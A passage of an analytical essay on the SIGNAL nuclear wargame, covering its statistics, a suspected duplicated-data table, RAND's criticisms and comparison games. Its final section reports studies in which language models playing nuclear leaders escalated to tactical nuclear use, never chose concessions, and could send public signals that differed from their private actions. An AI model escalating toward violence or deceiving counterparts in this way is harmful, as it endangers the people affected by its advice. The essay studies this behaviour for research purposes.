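Reddie and Goldblum also looked at which players used nuclear weapons first. Women had about 28 percent lower odds of doing so than men, a statistically significant difference. They contrast this with an earlier survey study by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, which found women just as likely as men to take hawkish positions. In the project's own survey, women were somewhat more likely than men to recommend nuclear use, but the difference was not statistically significant.

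The findings on expertise are harder to interpret. Players who reported knowledge of nuclear issues had about 26 percent lower odds of first use, but the difference was not significant at the usual 5 percent level. Reddie and Goldblum describe these players as having expertise in national security, but people who had worked in that field were no less likely to use nuclear weapons first. Each additional player who had worked in the field raised the odds that a game would include high-yield use by about 40 percent. That result is significant, but the same players had no detectable effect on nuclear use overall.

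In the survey, moderate and conservative respondents, whom the researchers grouped together, were more likely to recommend nuclear use, but SIGNAL games with more such players were less likely to include high-yield use. The odds of recommending nuclear use in the survey were about a third as high for respondents aged 30 or over as for younger ones. Age made no detectable difference in the games.

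These findings need caution because the researchers made many comparisons. Their five fullest models of the games each include six personal characteristics, which makes 30 tests. If none of the characteristics mattered, one or two tests would still be expected to pass the 5 percent threshold by chance. Three passed: women and first use, national-security work and high-yield use, and politics and high-yield use. None would pass under the simplest correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Random assignment does not help here either, because it did not determine players' sex or career.

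### A problem in the player-level table

Reddie and Goldblum compared whole games and also analyzed whether each of the 850 nuclear-armed players used a nuclear weapon at any point. The player results are suspiciously close to those for whole games.

| | Whole games | Individual players |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | 425 | 850 |
| Tailored-weapons coefficient | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Constant | 0.981 | 0.981 |
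| Standard error of the coefficient | 0.218 | 0.154 |
| Log likelihood | −248.129 | −496.257 |

The coefficients are identical. The log likelihood, which measures how well the model fits the data, is double the game-level figure apart from rounding. The standard error is smaller by a factor of the square root of two (0.218 / √2 = 0.154). An analyst would get these numbers by entering every game's outcome twice, once for Green and once for Purple.

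The table could be correct only if both nuclear powers used nuclear weapons in all 310 nuclear games. That is hard to believe, since players bluffed, made alliances and sometimes struck on the last turn. The researchers more likely recorded whether each player's game went nuclear, rather than whether that player used nuclear weapons.

This is an inference from the published numbers. The replication files could confirm or refute it, and Reddie and Goldblum direct readers to *Replication Datasets*, the collection that the Peace Research Institute Oslo keeps for the journal. If the inference is right, the main result does not change, because it comes from whole games, but the player-level model of nuclear use adds no new evidence. Reddie and Goldblum would then be wrong to take reassurance from its agreement with the game-level model.

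The first-use model avoids this problem because it identifies one first user in each nuclear game. But for the same reason, its estimate of the effect of tailored weapons largely repeats the game-level comparison.

The files could also show how many people played more than once, which is uncertain. The 425 games had 1,275 seats. Whetzel counted just over 1,100 sign-ups for about 900 games, which would have had about 2,700 seats, some filled by team members and computer players. Whetzel and colleagues, however, put the audience in the thousands. Letchford and colleagues kept the players' goals the same from game to game so that people could return.

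Repeat play makes the games less independent. If one aggressive person played ten times, researchers would learn less from those ten games than from ten games with different people, and the true margins of error would probably be wider than the published ones. Someone who had played in one condition might also carry habits into the other, which could obscure the difference between them. An analyst with anonymous player identifiers could adjust the standard errors or keep only each person's first game.

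### Why the game and the survey disagree

The disagreement is probably not due to chance. The 95 percent interval for the odds ratio ends at about 1.6 in the games and begins at 2.1 in the survey. Accounting for repeat players might widen the interval for the games, but the gap between the two estimates is large.

The high rate of nuclear use in the games does not explain the difference either, although it left less room for an increase. If tailored weapons had multiplied the odds by 3.7 in SIGNAL as they did in the survey, players would have used nuclear weapons in about 91 percent of treatment games. The experiment would almost certainly have detected a rise from 73 to 91 percent.

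Part of the survey's effect may come from the number of nuclear options in the list of answers. Respondents with tailored weapons had three, while those without them apparently had one. If people ticked each nuclear option independently, with a 33 percent chance for each, 70 percent of those with three options would tick at least one, which is close to the 64 percent who did. This crude calculation cannot explain the fall in high-yield recommendations, but it shows that a longer list could produce much of the increase without anyone becoming more willing to start a nuclear war.

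The most interesting explanation is that survey respondents had no opponent. Lakkaraju and Reddie described the survey as having "no dynamic interaction", and Reddie (2024) wrote in *A (Very) Brief Introduction to (War)Gaming* that wargames capture strategic interaction and surveys do not. A survey respondent can recommend a small nuclear strike without facing a response, but in SIGNAL the other nuclear power has the same weapons and can use them in reply.

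The survey may therefore measure how tempting the weapons are, while the game measures how tempting they remain once players fear retaliation. Supporters of tailored weapons would welcome this reading, since it means deterrence was working. But the same result would appear if SIGNAL's players saw nuclear weapons as ordinary playing pieces and did not care about their size. Survey respondents asked to advise a leader may have felt a real reluctance to use nuclear weapons, which a smaller weapon could reduce.

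The chat logs could help separate these explanations, because players who feared retaliation would probably have talked about it. Researchers could more easily test the explanation based on the list of answers by repeating the survey with the same number of nuclear options in both groups, or by allowing each respondent to choose only one action.

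## Criticisms, replies and evidence from other games

In March 2019, two months before the online version of SIGNAL came out, *Science* printed a letter about the project's proposal from Oberholtzer and colleagues, five researchers at RAND, a policy institute that has run wargames since the early Cold War. They objected that if the players are unlike real decision-makers, the results will be statistically significant but irrelevant. They also argued that counting outcomes doesn't show why players made their choices, and that fixed rules prevent ingenuity.

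Nacht signed the reply that *Science* printed with the letter. The answers below come from other papers, slides and interviews by team members, mostly without Nacht.

### Who should play

A larger experiment does nothing to fix the problem of the wrong players. Suppose SIGNAL's players react to tailored weapons differently from real leaders, by B percentage points. If SE is the standard error, the typical error in applying the result to real leaders is

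√( B² + SE² ).

SIGNAL's standard error is about 4.3 points, so with a B of 10 the total is 10.9. Doubling the number of games would reduce it only to 10.5.

The Sandia researchers had already responded to this criticism before the letter appeared. In *Expanding the Wargaming Toolbox*, Reinhardt, Epifanovskaya and colleagues (2018) argued that who plays affects the differences between capabilities less than it affects the outcomes themselves. They also planned to collect some data from more representative players, and cited research showing that politicians share some of other people's biases.

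That research, a 2018 study by Lior Sheffer and colleagues called *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, is an awkward choice because it found that elected politicians were often more prone to these biases than ordinary citizens. For instance, they had a stronger tendency to increase their commitment to a failing course when they had already invested in it. That difference seems important in a nuclear crisis.

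Joshua Kertzer's *Re-assessing elite–public gaps in political behavior* (2022) gives the team better support. Kertzer pooled 162 treatments tested on both political elites and the public, and concluded that political scientists overstate the gap between the two. Reddie and Goldblum cite this work alongside the RAND letter. It compares how the two groups respond to a change, which is what the SIGNAL team needs to know. But the evidence comes largely from surveys, and people may behave differently when an opponent can retaliate.

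SIGNAL's own evidence is weaker. Reddie and Goldblum report only negligible differences between games with more and fewer players who had markers of "elite-ness", meaning a degree, knowledge of the subject or work in national security. But they describe elites as current or former senior policymakers, and a player could have any of these markers without ever having been one.

Their models also test the wrong thing for this purpose. They show whether such players use nuclear weapons more or less often overall, while the RAND objection is that experts might respond differently to tailored weapons. Testing this requires an interaction term:

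ln( p / (1 − p) ) = b₀ + b₁x + b₂e + b₃xe

Here x is 1 for a game with tailored weapons and e is 1 for a game with expert players. The coefficient b₃ is the difference between the effect of tailored weapons on experts and their effect on everyone else. None of the models in the paper includes it. Even if experts had played in half of the 425 games, the standard error of b₃ would have been about 0.44, twice that of the main effect. The team would have had a good chance of detecting a difference only if the odds ratios for experts and non-experts differed by a factor of more than three.

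Reddie was later sympathetic to the view that players should resemble the people who handle the problem every day, in the podcast interview *Wargaming's Past, Present, and Future with Andrew Reddie* (McBrien, Reddie and Patja, 2024). But no three-star general will play a game a hundred times, so researchers have to decide how far to move from elite players to get enough data. One compromise would be to run the large experiment with the public, then play a smaller number of identical games with officials to see whether the effect is in the same direction.

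### Reasons and inventions

The complaint about counting outcomes applies more to the results paper than to the game. SIGNAL's software logged much of what led up to players' decisions, but Reddie and Goldblum analyzed only players' use of nuclear weapons. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) write that a wargame's value lies in how and why players decide as well as what they decide, particularly when the game is played only once or twice. They consider the discussion after the game essential because it lets players explain their reasoning.

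Rachel Tecott of the US Naval War College doubts that explaining and predicting can be kept apart. In *Article Review 157*, Tecott (2022) discusses an article that is in favor of using wargames for explanation but against using them for prediction. Tecott asks whether researchers who understand the causes of a behavior can also better predict what follows from it. This point makes the players' missing reasons more important, because a null result caused by fear of retaliation might carry over to a real crisis, while one caused by treating the weapons as playing pieces probably would not.

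Fixed rules are harder to defend against the charge that they exclude ingenuity. SIGNAL's players could invent agreements in the chat window, but they could not invent a military action, and a player who promised to disarm had no way to dismantle a weapon. An article in War on the Rocks, an online national security magazine, defends the traditional alternative, in which subject experts debate the result of each move using the best available data, their own judgment and sometimes dice. It argues that dismissing such games as insufficiently "data-driven" misses their purpose.

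The best-known case of ingenuity in a wargame supports both sides of the argument. In Millennium Challenge 2002, a large US military exercise, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper commanded the Red forces and sank much of the American fleet in a surprise attack. Open rules had allowed an idea that the planners did not expect, but the organizers then refloated the ships and restricted what Red could do. Tecott notes that adjudicators often work under time pressure and with their own teaching and research goals, and sometimes steer a game where they want it to go.

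Another article in the same magazine, *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, gives the rule of thumb that a wargame is the wrong tool if the answer you want is a number. This is good advice for the article's subject, missile performance, but less convincing for SIGNAL, where the number describes how often people make a certain choice. Expert games could still help, for example by revealing an unexpected move that the designers then add to SIGNAL as a new card.

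### When nuclear use has no special cost

Players used nuclear weapons in about 73 percent of SIGNAL games, but the rules did not penalize this, and the figure is not a forecast. League and Dawson (2026) add in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that wargames in general give players a strong bias toward action that real leaders do not have. Both work at Lawrence Livermore, one of the laboratories behind SIGNAL. Tecott points out that even in a more immersive game, it is a leap to assume that players think as policymakers would when millions of lives are at stake.

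The usual defense is that an inflated rate does not matter if it is equally inflated in both conditions. Whether this works depends on what is missing. Let c_H stand for everything that discourages a real leader from using a high-yield weapon, such as moral revulsion and the reaction of allies, and let c_T be the same for a tailored weapon. Let a be the log odds of nuclear use without these costs, and b the effect of the additional military options. As a rough model:

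Without tailored weapons: log odds = a − c_H

With tailored weapons: log odds = a + b − c_T

Difference: b + (c_H − c_T)

If the two costs are equal, they cancel and the comparison is still valid. But the critics' worry about the moral norm implies that c_T is smaller than c_H. SIGNAL's rules set both costs to zero, so the experiment measured b plus whatever reluctance the players brought with them. If the real gap between the costs were 0.5, that gap alone would mean tailored weapons raised the odds of nuclear use by about 65 percent, and SIGNAL's results could have shown none of that increase.

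The null result is therefore better evidence about how militarily useful small weapons are in the game than about the nuclear taboo. The designers could learn more by adding a penalty for nuclear use to some games and varying its size. Reddie and Goldblum ask whether different win conditions would change the results.

### Strategists and expert teams

For *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), Reid Pauly, a political scientist at Brown University, studied the archived records of 26 political-military games that American strategists played during the Cold War. These were team games with named countries and human umpires, and the players had experience in diplomacy or military strategy. Pauly found that they were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against adversaries that had none.

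This clashes with how readily SIGNAL's players used nuclear weapons, but it is hard to say which difference between the games is responsible. Pauly's players were experts, but they also argued in teams, played for a real country and knew what a nuclear war would mean for it. Reddie and Goldblum found no sign that players who worked in national security were more restrained in SIGNAL, so expertise alone may not explain the gap. The missing consequences of nuclear war in SIGNAL seem at least as likely an explanation.

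The archive has weaknesses too. Reddie and Goldblum note that several traditional wargames end when someone uses a nuclear weapon, so they cannot show what happens next. Tecott warns that a designer who wants players to leave with a healthy fear of escalation may build a different game from a designer who wants to measure escalation, and that researchers using old games have to allow for this. Pauly's study neither supports nor contradicts SIGNAL's main result, because nobody assigned tailored weapons to some of its games and withheld them from others.

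The International Crisis Wargame is an experiment with expert players. Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues developed it in 2017 to study how cyber operations affect nuclear stability, and first ran it with senior officials in May 2018. Groups of four to six people play the national security cabinet of "Our State", which has a dispute with its neighbor, "Other State". In the first of two scenarios, Other State seizes a contested region. In the second, Other State has invaded, its troops are killing civilians, and it is preparing nuclear weapons.

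The researchers randomly assign each group to one of four conditions. A group learns that its own nuclear command systems have a cyber vulnerability, that it can break into the adversary's, both, or neither. After discussing the crisis, the players write a plan, mark which actions it includes and rank their objectives. They then fill in individual surveys. Facilitators read from a script and may not add information. Because Other State is also scripted, it never reacts to the group's plan, and choices in the first scenario have no effect on the second.

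This design addresses two of the RAND objections fairly well, because many of the players are experts and the written plans record their reasons, but the sample is smaller. The 580 players in the published analysis would make roughly 100 to 145 groups, or about 30 in each condition. For an outcome that happens about half the time, the standard error of a comparison between two conditions would be around 13 percentage points. Pooling the conditions to compare all groups with a vulnerability against all groups without one reduces this to about 9 points, which is still twice SIGNAL's standard error.

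In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer reported that cyber vulnerabilities gave groups no immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons first. They saw a greater danger in groups that could break into the adversary's systems, because overconfidence in this ability encouraged more aggressive campaigns against the adversary's nuclear forces. The results loosely resemble SIGNAL's, since in both games a capability that theorists feared did not produce an obvious jump in nuclear use, though it may have affected how a conflict developed. But a cyber weapon and a small nuclear bomb are too different to conclude much from the resemblance.

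The International Crisis Wargame's design would be more useful for explaining why SIGNAL and its matching survey disagreed. Like a survey, it has no opponent who can retaliate, but its players have to argue with each other before they decide. If Schneider's groups received tailored nuclear weapons and nuclear use rose sharply, as it did in the survey, that would suggest that facing a live opponent made SIGNAL's players less willing to use nuclear weapons.

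### Language models as players

Software can play thousands of games without needing three people to be online. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London had three large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, play the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in a crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 matches with 329 turns in total. Newer models have since overtaken all three.

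On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne adapted the options from Kahn's escalation ladder and described them to the models only in words, with no numbers for severity. Simulated accidents occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one.

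| Share of games in which the model reached each level | Nuclear signaling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Panda and Reddie report tactical nuclear use in 20 of 21 games, or 95 percent. They count a game if either side used a tactical nuclear weapon, while Payne's table counts each model separately. The table also includes accidental escalation. Both times GPT-5.2 reached all-out war, an accident had pushed an already extreme choice to the top of the ladder, so some of the tactical use may have been accidental too.

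None of the models ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions. Nuclear threats seldom worked, with opponents de-escalating after only 25 percent of 268 nuclear-level actions.

The result most relevant to SIGNAL is that GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a time limit (eight of eight, by the table's count) but in only 17 percent of its open-ended games (one of six). Payne cautions that the deadlines were part of the scenarios, so their effect cannot be fully separated from that of the rest of the story. Still, SIGNAL's players also knew when their game would end, and in 41 of the 425 games they used nuclear weapons only in the final round.

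Payne's broader claim is that AI simulation can be a powerful tool for strategic analysis, provided that researchers calibrate it against what they know about human reasoning. Panda and Reddie reply that games between language models provide data about language models, not about people. They call it a "category error" to treat such a contest as a wargame, because a wargame is a method for studying human judgment. (Nacht is not an author of their essay.)

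Panda and Reddie also offer a plausible but unproven explanation for the escalation. The classic texts on nuclear strategy deal mostly with threats and resolve, and there is much less writing about how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on being believed, and discuss their doubts in private. A model trained on the public record would therefore learn the threats without the doubts.

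The two sides are closer than the exchange suggests, since Payne also describes the work as a study of "machine psychology". They differ over what the games can show about theories of international politics. GPT-5.2 had nuclear superiority in its open-ended games and lost every one it played against the other two models. Payne takes this as a challenge to the theory that more powerful states prevail. But that theory is about governments, and a language model's cautious play is evidence against it only if governments behave in the same way.

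League and Dawson question whether the models cause the escalation. They had AI players run two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute, and the players found ways to avoid war. Giving one side new tactical nuclear weapons made no difference. But when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, nuclear use followed. They ran each version only a few times, and their players could write their own moves, while Payne's picked from a menu, so they do not claim to know which feature mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with one model, varying the goals and the format of the moves separately.

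Their suspicion also applies to SIGNAL, because its rules set the players' goals. A game that gave players a country to look after but no score might produce far less nuclear use.

League and Dawson also want to widen the definition of a wargame to include any decision-maker, because they expect AI will increasingly advise leaders or share in their decisions. If so, the behavior of models is worth studying for its own sake. They warn, however, that running one model a thousand times is like weighing a steak a thousand times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a very precise but wrong answer. RAND's researchers made much the same objection about SIGNAL's human players.

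In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth, Schneider and colleagues gave the same game, a fictional crisis between the United States and China, to 214 national security experts and to language models. They found considerable agreement between the human and simulated teams at a high level, but significant differences in individual actions. The models could be more aggressive, and changes in the scenario affected them strongly. They were also poor at imitating different kinds of people. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to its choices.
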